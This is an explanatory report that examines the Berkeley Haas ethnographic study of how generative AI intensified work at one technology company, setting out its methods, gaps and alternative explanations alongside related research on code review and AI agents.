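# The Berkeley Haas study on generative AI and work intensification

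## What was claimed, and the measures needed to judge it

The Berkeley Haas study examined how generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, changed daily work at one US technology company of about 200 people. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, observed and interviewed staff over eight months of 2025. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, published in Harvard Business Review on 9 February 2026, reports that staff who chose to use AI worked faster, took on more kinds of task and let work spread into more of the day.

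ITPro quotes the researchers as writing that AI tools "didn't reduce work, they consistently intensified it". Work intensification means more effort, a faster pace or more tasks in each hour of work, so it can rise even when hours do not. The company offered AI subscriptions to all its staff but did not require anyone to use them, so an order to use the tools cannot explain the extra work. Informal pressure could still have contributed, such as seeing a colleague suddenly get through twice as much.

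### The expectation it contradicted

Promoters of generative AI promised that it would take over routine drafting, summarizing and debugging (finding and fixing errors in code) in offices and give workers the time back. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted how often they present the technology as a way to make workers' lives easier. In November 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* still opened with the idea that AI should have cut workloads and given people time back.

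The promise that AI will free up time assumes that AI shortens tasks and that the amount of work stays roughly fixed. Ranganathan and Ye dispute only the second assumption. The magazine's summary of their article describes surging productivity alongside "cognitive fatigue, unsustainable hours, and other problems". An experiment in which people write a memo faster with AI therefore neither refutes them nor supports the promise of free time, because both claims depend on what people do with the time they save.

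### The authors and the status of the research

Ranganathan is an associate professor at Haas, where she has worked since 2021 after six years on the Stanford faculty, according to ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts. Her listed fields include work and technological change. She has a master's degree in international and comparative labor from Cornell and a doctorate from MIT's Sloan School of Management, according to the King Center on Global Development's profile *Aruna Ranganathan*. Ye is a researcher at Haas.

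Ranganathan and Benson's earlier paper, *A Numbers Game* (2020), bears closely on the AI study. It examined a garment factory in Bangalore, India, whose managers had fitted some production lines with radio-frequency devices that counted each worker's output in real time. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* (2020), Ranganathan and her assistants spent nearly two years interviewing several dozen workers and managers, and gathered six years of daily productivity figures from before and after the devices arrived. Productivity rose on the lines that made trousers, which the factory considered simple work. Workers there had turned the count into a private game, though nobody rewarded them for going faster or punished them for not doing so. Productivity fell on the jacket lines, where workers thought of their work as a craft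 and came to feel devalued.

People can speed themselves up without a manager asking, because a tool makes speed satisfying. The AI study describes a similar pattern. But the same device raised effort on one kind of garment and lowered it on another, so what happened at one software company may not happen in a hospital or a law firm.

The garment study appeared in the American Sociological Review, an academic journal, while the AI study appeared in a magazine for managers, where editors rather than academic referees decide what to print. Its authors call the research "in-progress", and Fortune (2026) repeated that description. Willison (2026), a software developer who linked to the article the day it appeared, referred to its "initial findings". Searches of the web, the news and one large preprint server found no working paper or journal version as of December 2026. The searches did not cover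 the authors' own publication lists or SSRN, where management scholars often post drafts, so a fuller version may exist.

Referees would normally want to know how many of the 40 or so interviewees described each pattern, how the researchers sorted the responses, and which employees did not fit the patterns. These details matter because "consistently" is a claim about frequency. The article is good evidence that people at this company experienced intensification, but weaker evidence of how many did, and it cannot be used to estimate a rate for office workers in general.

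### Terms from software work

The company makes technology, and much of the later evidence also comes from programmers, so a few terms recur.

- A *prompt* is the instruction or question that a person gives to an AI system.
- An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps largely on its own, such as changing a program and then testing the change, while the person does something else.
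- *Vibe-coding* means making software by describing the desired result to an AI in ordinary language, often without reading the resulting code closely.
- A *pull request* is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project's shared code.
- *Code review* is the check that a colleague makes of those changes before they go in.

The last three can combine so that time saved by one person becomes work for another. Vibe-coding lets somebody who cannot program produce a pull request in an afternoon, but an engineer still has to review it.

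### Five things to measure

The magazine's summary combines productivity, fatigue and hours in a single sentence, as does much of the reporting on AI at work. These are different quantities that each need their own kind of evidence, and one can rise while another falls.

*Time per task* is how long a person needs to finish one defined piece of work to an acceptable standard. The result depends heavily on when timing stops. An AI system might draft a memo in two minutes and leave its user with twenty minutes of checking figures. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners in nine organizations. The practitioners reported saving time but also spending effort on supplying context, prompting, and reviewing, correcting and integrating the AI's output. The researchers could not determine whether total cognitive workload had gone up or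 down. If they had timed only the first drafts, they would probably have recorded a clear time saving.

The *number and range of tasks* can grow separately. A support worker who closes thirty customer queries a day instead of twenty has more of the same work, while a designer who starts writing code has a new kind of work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) draws this distinction in its review of earlier research and cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time without any detectable change in their mix of tasks. Other evidence points towards a wider range. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Found That AI Is Blurring Career Boundaries* (2026), OpenAI analyzed more than 800,000 work-related conversations and found employees increasingly using ChatGPT for specialist tasks from other departments.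 Such conversations show what people ask for, but not how long they worked or whether the request spared a specialist any effort.

Ranganathan and Ye use the term "task expansion" for workers taking on tasks that used to belong to others or that nobody would have done. This was largely voluntary at the company they studied, but it may not be elsewhere. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), which gathered accounts from software professionals, had to take over data science work after layoffs that the participant blamed on AI. A count of tasks would not distinguish voluntary from forced expansion, though workers might feel very differently about the two.

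*Hours worked* is the time a person spends on the job, including ordinary short breaks. Monitoring software often measures the *workday span* instead, which is the time from the first recorded activity of the day to the last, including all pauses. Someone who answers a message at 7:30 in the morning, works normal office hours and sends one last prompt at 9 in the evening has a span of thirteen and a half hours, but may have worked eight. A Tech Times UK headline described people "working up to 90 minutes longer a day", but the figures, from the workplace software company ActivTrak, were spans, as the reporter explained further down in the article. The difference is especially important for this study because small pieces of work in the early morning and evening can lengthen the span by hours while adding only minutes of work.

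*Intensity* is how much effort, speed or variety a person packs into each of those hours. No single instrument measures it. Researchers can count tasks finished per hour or jobs open at once, watch how often people pause, or ask them how hard they are working. A second participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* said managers now assumed that everything went faster, "so they're giving me more work to do in less time". Other participants had no such experience, and some found that AI had made their work easier. Intensification evidently occurs in more than one workplace but is far from universal.

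Workload creep, the gradual growth in how much work a person handles, is especially hard to measure with questionnaires because workers often don't notice it and so can't report it. A researcher who spends months in the office is more likely to see it, which is one argument for the method Ranganathan and Ye chose.

*Strain* is the effect on the person, such as tiredness, tension or trouble switching off. Its extreme form is burnout, a lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work, which researchers normally measure with a validated questionnaire. Intense work does not always cause strain. The trouser workers in Bangalore sped up and told the researchers that the work had become fun, though one worker who disliked the devices complained of added pressure. Strain can also take months to appear, so a person who enjoys the first month of faster work may be worn out by the sixth.

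### One working day, measured five ways

An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. An analyst works an eight-hour day writing reports. Before AI, each report takes her 80 minutes, so she writes five in 400 minutes and spends the remaining 80 minutes on coffee, conversation and looking out of the window. Economists call this on-the-job leisure, meaning paid working time spent on rest or private matters.

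With AI, each report takes her 50 minutes, including checking. If she still wrote five a day, she would finish in 250 minutes and save two and a half hours, as promised. Suppose instead that she writes seven, and also makes four small fixes to her team's software that she would once have left to an engineer. Each fix takes 20 minutes.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report | 80 minutes | 50 minutes |
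| Number and range of tasks | 5 reports | 7 reports and 4 software fixes |
| Hours worked | 8 | 8 |
| Intensity: tasks per hour | about 0.6 | about 1.4 |
| Intensity: time for pauses | 80 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Strain | unknown | unknown |

She finishes every report faster, and her employer gets two more of them a day. Three researchers could measure this change correctly and still report different results. One who timed the reports would find that each took over a third less time. Another who read her timesheets would find no change in her hours. A third who sat beside her would see a much denser day, with more than twice as many tasks to start, check and finish, and half an hour less rest.

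Only she can say whether she goes home more tired. The software fixes might be the part of the day she likes best. If an engineer has to review them, some of the added workload falls on someone whose day the table doesn't show.

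## How the fieldwork was done and what it can show

Ranganathan and Ye used ethnography, which is sustained observation of people in their own setting. They observed staff in person two days a week from April to December 2025, followed the company's internal communication channels, and did more than 40 in-depth interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations.

The researchers give no total for their days on site, but two days a week over eight months, or about 35 weeks, comes to about 70 days. Holidays and missed visits would lower that figure, and a start in early April with a finish in late December would raise it, so 60 to 80 days is a fair range. At eight hours a day, 70 days is 560 hours, which is less than three hours per person if divided evenly among 200 employees. However, an observer in a meeting sees several people at once, and some staff surely got far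 more attention than others.

### What Ye did on site

Ye, a doctoral student, told Laura Counts of Berkeley Haas in an interview that she watched how people structured their days and moved between tasks, and which tools they used for which work. She also sat in on meetings and joined everyday conversations, where she could hear staff discuss or argue about AI.

Her interviews were semi-structured, meaning she brought a list of topics but followed up on whatever people raised. She asked people to walk her through their workflows, then discussed what had changed since AI arrived: what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day. Starting from a concrete workflow is good practice because it makes it harder for people to answer with a general opinion about AI.

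One of those questions, about what people now attempt, favors answers about additions to their work, and Ye mentions no matching question about what they had stopped doing. She may well have asked one, since she was condensing months of interviews into a few sentences. If she didn't, the interviews would have been better at detecting added work than reduced work.

Ye told Counts that the researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work. As she spent time at the company, she noticed a pattern in how hard people were working that did not fit the usual story about AI. This makes it less likely that the researchers simply found what they were looking for. But observations that suggest an idea cannot also independently test it. A test would need a second company, or at least a deliberate search at the first one for people whose workload had shrunk. Ranganathan and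 Ye do not describe such a search.

Ranganathan and Ye mention threads on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which engineers helped colleagues with AI-assisted code. Slack messages are timestamped, and companies often keep them for years. A count of evening messages before and after the company bought its AI subscriptions would have given a crude measure of whether work had spread into the evening, but the researchers don't publish one.

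### The AI tools and the lack of a mandate

The company offered its staff commercially available AI tools, which Ranganathan and Ye do not name. A claim that these were ChatGPT and Gemini, and that the company encouraged but did not require their use, is unconfirmed. It has no traceable source, and neither the article nor Ye's interview with Counts supports it.

Which AI products the staff used matters because people develop different habits with a chat window than with an agent that works in the background. Some staff ran several agents in parallel, so the company's tools evidently went beyond chat. Whether managers encouraged AI use also matters, because the researchers' most interesting claim is that people took on more work without anyone asking them to. Encouragement from a manager would put mild pressure on staff that a subscription alone would not.

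The lack of a mandate also makes the AI use that Ye saw easier to interpret. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Query counts bunched at the threshold, and 31 percent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. Staff at the company Ye observed had no quota to fill, so their prompts were more likely to be part of real work.

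### What months of watching can establish

Ethnography is useful for finding things that nobody thought to ask about. Engineers at the company coached colleagues who were vibe-coding and finished those colleagues' incomplete pull requests. Few people designing a questionnaire in early 2025 would have thought to ask about this. Much of the help took place in Slack threads or at somebody's desk, so it would not have appeared in records of formal code review.

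This kind of fieldwork is also good at showing how small acts add up. Typing a prompt over lunch takes seconds, and no one enters it on a timesheet. A researcher who is around for months can see the same person do it week after week, and can ask later whether lunch still feels like a break. Ye told Counts she was most surprised that people talked about momentum when they described individual moments of working with AI, but some said they felt busier or more stretched when they looked back over their work as a whole. A single questionnaire might have picked up only one of those feelings, depending on its wording.

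Causes are harder to establish. Suppose a designer who has never programmed uses AI to write code, and an engineer then spends an hour repairing it. An observer could reasonably conclude that AI led to that hour of work, but not that it increased the total amount of work at the company. The designer may have dropped another task that afternoon, and the engineer may have saved two hours with AI that morning. Ethnography can trace how extra work arises in particular episodes, but measuring the net effect requires totals that nobody at the company appears to have collected.

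About 40 interviews can give only a rough idea of how common a pattern is. If, for example, the researchers had picked 40 of the 200 employees at random and 20 of them had described working through lunch, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole workforce would be about 36 to 64 percent. Even that range assumes honest answers as well as a random sample. It would also apply only to this company, and a study of one company can't show how common the pattern is at technology companies in general.

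Other researchers have studied more companies in less depth. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The study can show whether a pattern appears at many companies, but with little more than one interview at each, the researchers had little chance to check one person's account against a colleague's, as Ye could every week.

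To estimate the size of an effect, researchers need records and a comparison group. A common method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among people who did not adopt AI from the change over the same period among people who did. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Scott Counts, 2026) applied this method to logged activity in Microsoft's office software at several large companies. Among people who used the AI system more than 100 times in 20 weeks, adoption was associated with a 21.2 percent increase in actions in applications such as Word and a 7.1 percent increase in communication. Ethnography cannot produce figures like these, but the logs do not record whether anyone wanted to do the additional work or felt worse for it.

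Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used the same method on Danish administrative records and found no effect on recorded hours. They ruled out any change larger than 2 percent two years after the launch of ChatGPT, even though employers were reorganizing tasks around AI. Work can intensify without any change in recorded hours, so this finding is compatible with the Berkeley account, but it is a good reason not to read the Berkeley article as evidence that AI lengthens the paid working week in general.

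### What Ranganathan and Ye did not report

Several things that a reader would need in order to judge the size of the problem are missing from the article.

| Missing information | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Counted hours | Whether prompts at lunch and in the evening added minutes or hours to the week |
| Scores on a burnout questionnaire | Whether anyone was burned out, as opposed to busy or tired |
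| A comparison group | Whether people who did not use AI became busier too |
| A measured baseline from before AI | How full people's days were to begin with |
| How the researchers chose interviewees | Whether keen AI users were over-represented |
| How many people described each pattern | Whether a pattern was typical or came from a memorable few |

The lack of burnout scores matters most for how people have read the study. Early in the article, Ranganathan and Ye write that workload creep "can" lead to burnout, which is a prediction. Later they call fatigue and burnout "the cumulative effect" on workers, but they report no measurement that would support this stronger wording. Some interviewees said their breaks no longer refreshed them, which is a plausible early sign of strain but well short of burnout.

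Ranganathan and Ye do not explain how they chose their interviewees, though this would have taken only a sentence or two. Chatham House's *Workplace AI in China* (2024), which draws on more than 50 interviews from two months of fieldwork in Shenzhen and Beijing, explains that its author began with people in her existing network and found the rest through referrals. Interviewees found this way tend to know one another and may think alike, but readers who know about the method can allow for that. Ranganathan and Ye also give the number of interviews but not the number of people interviewed, so "more than 40 interviews" could mean that they spoke to a fifth of the staff, or to fewer people more than once.

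### Other explanations for what they saw

The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the company could have produced some of the same observations. The most ordinary possibility is that the company had more work to do in 2025. A growing business or a product deadline makes people work faster and later whether or not they use AI. Long hours are common elsewhere in the industry. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described development pushes that can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week.

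Ranganathan and Ye give no figures for the company's growth, hiring or release schedule, but they write that workers absorbed work that might previously have justified hiring someone. AI may have let people do more, so that the company needed fewer new staff, or the company may have held back on hiring and left existing staff to cope with whatever tools they had. The second possibility is realistic, since people interviewed by Anthropic described few layoffs but reduced hiring. However, a deadline or a hiring freeze does not explain everything, because neither enables a designer to write code.

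Fear of losing their jobs could also lead people to volunteer for more work. In a survey of 373 technology workers covered in KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* (2026), 76 percent of those in work were concerned about AI's effect on their job security. The survey came from an advocacy group and its respondents described themselves as tech workers, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the worry is clearly widespread. If workers at the company Ye observed shared it, AI would still be part of the reason they did more, but "voluntary" would have a different meaning. Ranganathan and Ye describe people who did more because AI made it feel possible and often rewarding, not because they were trying to avoid being laid off.

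Worried employees may also exaggerate. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees overstate how much AI has helped them. An interviewee at a company that has just bought AI subscriptions might do the same with a visiting researcher, particularly if unsure who will read the results. Ye's time on site reduces this risk somewhat, because exaggeration is much harder to keep up for months in front of someone sitting nearby than for an hour in an interview. Gizmodo also warned against assuming that the feeling of greater productivity at the company was more than an illusion. Observation alone cannot settle that objection, because watching a person work quickly does not show whether the work was any good.

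Enthusiastic AI users may have influenced the findings more than others because they were easier to notice. A researcher studying AI is more likely to notice somebody with three agents running and a half-finished prototype on the screen than somebody who uses AI to finish a report early and then goes home. This could make a large difference, because people in the same job vary a great deal in whether they use AI at all. In a nationally representative US survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*) found that fewer than half of workers adopt generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks where it is used. Adoption was presumably higher at the technology company Ranganathan and Ye studied, which gave employees free subscriptions, but they do not report the rate.

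Employees who already work long days may be more likely to take up AI tools, as Tech Times UK pointed out about the ActivTrak figures. The same could be true in the Berkeley Haas study. If the most ambitious tenth of the staff took up AI first, a researcher would find AI use and overwork in the same people even if neither had caused the other.

Ye's interviewees also had to rely on memory to compare their current work with their work before AI, and by April 2025 ChatGPT had been available for more than two years. People who feel stretched today may remember the past as calmer than it was. The researchers also watched the work for eight months, which partly addresses this problem. Ye could check a claim that someone often sent prompts over lunch by watching, and a claim that their workload had grown since the spring by comparing it with what she had seen then. But she could not check what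 their days had been like before AI, because staff already had the tools when she was observing them. The claim that work intensified during the fieldwork therefore has better support than the claim that it is more intense than it was without AI.

Even changes within those eight months could have more than one explanation, because AI companies released stronger models and coding agents throughout 2025. Ranganathan and Ye describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which faster work raises expectations, and higher expectations make people rely more on AI. Steadily improving tools could produce a similar upward trend without this cycle, because people would take on more each time the tools could handle more. If better tools drive the growth, it should level off when they stop improving, whereas a cycle of rising expectations could continue for some time afterwards. No one has been able to observe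 such a pause, because AI agents have become far more capable since the fieldwork ended. The habits Ye saw may therefore already be out of date.

### A design that would measure the effect

The most direct way to deal with these alternatives would be to give teams AI tools at different times, in an order chosen by lottery. No team would have the tools for the first two or three months, which would provide the missing baseline. One group of teams would then get access, a second group a few months later, and a third after that. Each group would serve as a comparison for the earlier groups until it got the tools itself.

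Suppose, for illustration, that teams with AI go from 41 to 45 hours a week. Over the same months, teams still waiting for access go from 41 to 44 because the company is preparing a product launch. The launch then accounts for three of the four extra hours and AI for one. An observer who saw only the teams with AI could easily attribute all four to AI.

The researchers would log active working time and pauses as well as the span of the workday. They would also give everyone the same validated questionnaire on strain before the rollout and every couple of months afterwards, for at least a year. The main result would be an intention-to-treat estimate, which is the average effect of being offered the tools. It would include people who never used them, so that differences between enthusiasts who adopted the tools and people who didn't would not distort the comparison.

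Researchers can estimate the effects of a change within a single company if different parts of the company adopt it at different times. The medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied later revised its incentives and lowered its monthly target from 200 queries to 100, and its branches made the change on different dates. By comparing branches, the researchers estimated that the change cut the number of queries by 30 percent, and that repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7 percent. They measured the effects of a target, not of AI itself, but the same approach would work for measuring effects on working hours and strain.

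Two difficulties would remain. First, work spills over between teams, so engineers still waiting for AI might spend their days repairing code from designers who already had it. AI would then make the waiting teams busier too, and the comparison would understate its effect. Assigning whole offices or companies to each date would reduce this problem but require a much larger study. Second, few technology companies would now agree to withhold AI from anyone, and staff at those that did could turn to their personal accounts. A more realistic trial might stagger the introduction of a new kind of agent, or of a rule limiting its use in the evening. It would measure the effect of that one change, but not how work with AI compares with work without it.

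An ethnographer should still spend time with some of the teams, because activity logs could show that designers were completing more software tasks and engineers were working later, but probably not that the engineers were staying late to finish the designers' code.

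## What the researchers saw at the company

Ranganathan and Ye identified three forms of intensification. Staff took on tasks outside their own jobs, did small pieces of work during breaks and evenings, and kept several tasks going at once. The researchers indicate how common each habit was only with words such as "many", "several" and "some".

### Task expansion

Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People across the company also attempted work they would once have outsourced, put off or avoided.

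Without AI, a designer who wants a small change to a product usually has to ask an engineer, explain the change and wait. People drop many ideas because they aren't worth a colleague's time. An AI tool can supply the missing programming knowledge and immediately help correct each mistake, so the designer can attempt the change alone. Workers described this as "just trying things". The experiments added up without anyone having to decide to take on a bigger job, and Ye told Counts that people came to see more tasks as part of their own work.

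Some of this expansion only moves work from one employee to another. If a designer makes a change that an engineer would otherwise have made, the designer is busier but the company does no more in total. Other expansion adds to the total, as when a designer builds a prototype that nobody would otherwise have built. Ranganathan and Ye report both kinds but do not say how much there was of each.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, in the middle of the Berkeley fieldwork. They estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Anthropic's Claude models would not have been done otherwise. Examples included interactive dashboards, additional documentation and small repairs that nobody had thought worth the time. They used Claude for about 59 percent of their work, so the new tasks would make up roughly a sixth of everything they did. These are estimates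 by people who work for the company that makes the tool, but they suggest that new work can be a substantial part of task expansion.

The same employees reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of tasks while producing considerably more. Anthropic could not tell from its data whether they spent the saved time on more engineering, checking Claude's output or life outside work.

If ten workers at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied each took on four more hours of work a week, together they could absorb the work of a potential full-time hire. This could go unnoticed because each of them might experience the extra hours as a series of 20-minute experiments. Other employers change jobs deliberately. People Anthropic interviewed at 58 companies said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles. Such a reorganization at least gives a manager an occasion to ask what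 each person should stop doing.

### The additional work for engineers

As their colleagues began to produce code, engineers spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding that work. Besides doing formal code review, they coached colleagues who were vibe-coding and finished their incomplete pull requests. A count of finished tasks would include a designer's new feature but not the half hour an engineer spent helping with it.

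The work falls to engineers because people who can't read code have trouble telling whether it is finished. A change may run correctly on the designer's screen and still break another part of the product. An engineer reviewing handwritten code can ask the colleague who wrote it why a line is there, but a colleague who vibe-coded the software may not know.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call this problem "reviewability debt", meaning the explaining, testing and taking of responsibility that a contributor skips and a reviewer must then do. The 239 practitioners they surveyed were willing to review AI-written code if the change was limited in scope, came with reasons and tests, and had a person behind it who would answer questions and maintain the code. A designer's first pull request could meet those conditions, but not if it was half-finished.

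Code reviewers elsewhere also report a growing burden. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 people there. They asked some respondents how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI.

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agreed, or reported more | Disagreed, or reported less |
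|---|---|---|
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Authors cannot explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewers feel pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| Authors do not respect the reviewer's time | 22% | 31% |

Only 9 percent of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been more willing to respond. The last row is evidence against the idea that respondents complained about everything. Most of the people whose code they reviewed were presumably professional programmers, so the results do not show how much harder it is to review a designer's code.

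Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used a comparison group in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code to programmers. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so they compared projects in those languages with projects in others. The least active contributors made 43.5 percent more commits (saved changes to the code). The experienced core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code but made 19 percent fewer commits.

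This is close to what Ranganathan and Ye saw between designers and engineers, and the comparison makes it more likely that AI was the cause. But Copilot in 2021 was far weaker than the agents of 2025, and many open-source contributors are volunteers. The core developers also seem to have swapped one kind of work for another, whereas Ranganathan and Ye say the reviewing and coaching added to engineers' workloads.

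Engineers can also use AI to review code. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 78 percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. People with the most to review may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed software projects before and after they adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adoption, the projects' maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, with about 14 percent more comments on each. One reason was that both people and bots submitted more code.

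### Blurred boundaries

Many employees prompted AI at lunch, in meetings or while waiting for a file to load. Some sent a "quick last prompt" just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Starting a task is often hard because a person has to decide how to begin, but with an AI tool, one rough sentence is enough. Work that used to need a free half hour could therefore begin in a one-minute gap.

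Prompting an AI also felt more like chatting than working. Ranganathan and Ye write that this made it easy for work to spill into evenings and early mornings without anyone intending it. Ye gave Counts the example of people who sent a prompt in the evening because they had thought of an idea.

A prompt sent just before leaving work also gives the worker a reason to check for the result that evening. Someone who sends one at six o'clock can expect an answer by the time she gets home. The researchers do not report how often people checked. If they often did, a habit meant to keep the AI running while they were away would have taken up some of their evening.

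Typing a prompt for a minute at lunch adds almost nothing to the working week, but the person may then spend more of the break wondering about the reply. Some workers realized, often only in hindsight, that their downtime no longer restored them as it had before prompting during breaks became a habit. They could now always take their work a little further. Ranganathan and Ye say that the boundary between work and the rest of life became easier to cross but did not disappear.

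Willison, the software developer who linked to the article when it appeared, had talked to people with a more serious problem, who were losing sleep because they could not resist building another feature with "just one more prompt". However, some of the engineers in Anthropic's 2025 study were glad that Claude helped them overcome procrastination by making it easier to get started. The benefit and the harm have the same source, because a tool that makes dull tasks easier to start does so late at night as well as during the workday.

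### Multitasking

When employees at the company gave a task to an AI agent, they did other work while it ran. They wrote code by hand while AI generated an alternative version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived tasks they had long put off, since AI could "handle them" in the background. Ye told Counts that people also left AI running while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings. They did this partly because they felt they had a partner who could help them get through their work.

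Workers had to supervise the AI, however. Whenever an agent finishes or gets stuck, somebody has to remember what the task was, judge the result and decide what to do next. A person running three agents that each need attention every 15 minutes has to do this once every five minutes on average. Ranganathan and Ye describe workers continually switching their attention, frequently checking the AI's output and accumulating open tasks. People felt they were always juggling, even when the work seemed productive.

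Willison recognized this from his own work, though he feels the strain within hours rather than months. He often runs two or three projects in parallel and gets a lot done, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

Agents have since become much more common, and Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported from the same study that waiting for human input took up 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents had risen from 10 to 22 percent.

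*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers have to decide what to leave unread. The agents give them little help because they do not distinguish well between urgent and trivial requests. One engineer compared them to someone who raises the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

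Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the agents and one employee described constant pressure to use them for everything. But a researcher in its 2025 study, who ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem, found working this way exciting and more creative.

### The self-reinforcing cycle

Ranganathan and Ye argue that these habits fed one another in a cycle:

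1. AI speeds up some tasks.
2. Faster work raises expectations of speed.
3. Working at higher speed makes people rely more on AI.
4. As they rely more on AI, they attempt a wider range of tasks.
5. The wider range increases the amount of work and packs it more densely into the day.

Several of these steps are based on direct observation. The researchers saw people work faster with AI and take on unfamiliar tasks, as well as the reviewing and juggling that followed.

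Many workers said they felt more pressure than before they used AI. Ranganathan and Ye attribute this to higher expectations, set less by explicit demands than by what people could see around them. Once one colleague has produced a prototype in an afternoon, taking a week starts to look slow. This explanation is plausible, but they quote no worker who describes it. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, some of the pressure was explicit. One interviewee mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and another complained that leaders assumed AI could do a job in 40 minutes and left no time for review.

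The claim that higher speed made people rely more on AI has the least support, because the researchers give no example of it. It could easily be true, since someone who has promised a report by noon because AI can draft it does not have time to write it without AI. But people may also rely more on a tool because it has improved or they have learned to use it well. At Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available.

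The researchers also do not explain how the end of the sequence, more and denser work, leads back to the beginning. Presumably people with too much to do turn to AI to cope. Ye gave Counts a shorter version that does form a loop, in which greater capability increases output, higher output raises expectations, and those expectations push people to expand their work again. Ye said that such a cycle "can form", which is more cautious than the article, which describes the cycle as having already happened.

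Even a real cycle of rising output and expectations can level off. Suppose AI raises a person's output by 10 percent, and each increase raises expectations enough to cause another increase half as large. Output then rises by 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5, and levels off at 20 percent above where it started, leaving the person with a heavier but stable workload. If each increase caused another of the same size, output would keep rising until the person ran out of time or energy. Ranganathan and Ye publish no series of measurements that would show which case was closer to what happened at the company.

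### Reported strain and predicted burnout

Many workers said they were doing more at once and felt more pressure than before they used AI. Workers also described poorer recovery. Several felt more productive but no less busy, and in some cases busier. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded that "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more."

This remark is more modest than the article's title. The engineer is sure only that the free time never came, and "the same amount" could mean no increase in work. Even that counts against the promise that AI would reduce workloads. But workers whose workloads stayed the same are in a very different position from those whose workloads keep growing, and the interviews probably included both.

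People described momentum in individual moments, but they sometimes felt stretched or less able to disconnect when they considered their work as a whole. Ye interprets this as AI-assisted work feeling good in short bursts while strain builds up over time. The accounts fit that interpretation, but people may also judge a single task and a whole job by different standards. Many office workers would say they feel stretched if asked about their job in general, whether or not they use AI.

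Ranganathan and Ye mainly describe burnout, staff turnover, errors, poor decisions and lower-quality work as risks that may follow once the excitement of experimenting fades. One passage treats burnout as already happening but gives no measurements, so it is safest to read that as a prediction too. They do not report that anyone resigned or took sick leave because of overwork, or that faulty code reached customers. A 200-person company would normally know how many employees left during the year and how many faults its customers reported, so some of these risks would have been fairly easy to check.

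The engineers' repairs are the closest thing to evidence of lower quality. They show that some AI-assisted code had problems, but also that someone caught them. Engineers could become too tired or too busy to keep doing this properly. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47 percent of respondents said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said this happened less often. In the same survey, 53 percent said they had less patience and focus for reviewing than before. Some interviewees also thought that small faults were going unnoticed more often, though the researchers did not count these faults.

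## Why faster tasks can add up to more work

The same arithmetic explains the designers' prototypes and the engineers' repairs. The total time spent on a kind of work is the number of tasks multiplied by the time per task. If AI halves the time per task, people save time only if they do fewer than twice as many tasks. If it cuts the time per task by 30 percent, doing 43 percent more tasks uses up all the time saved.

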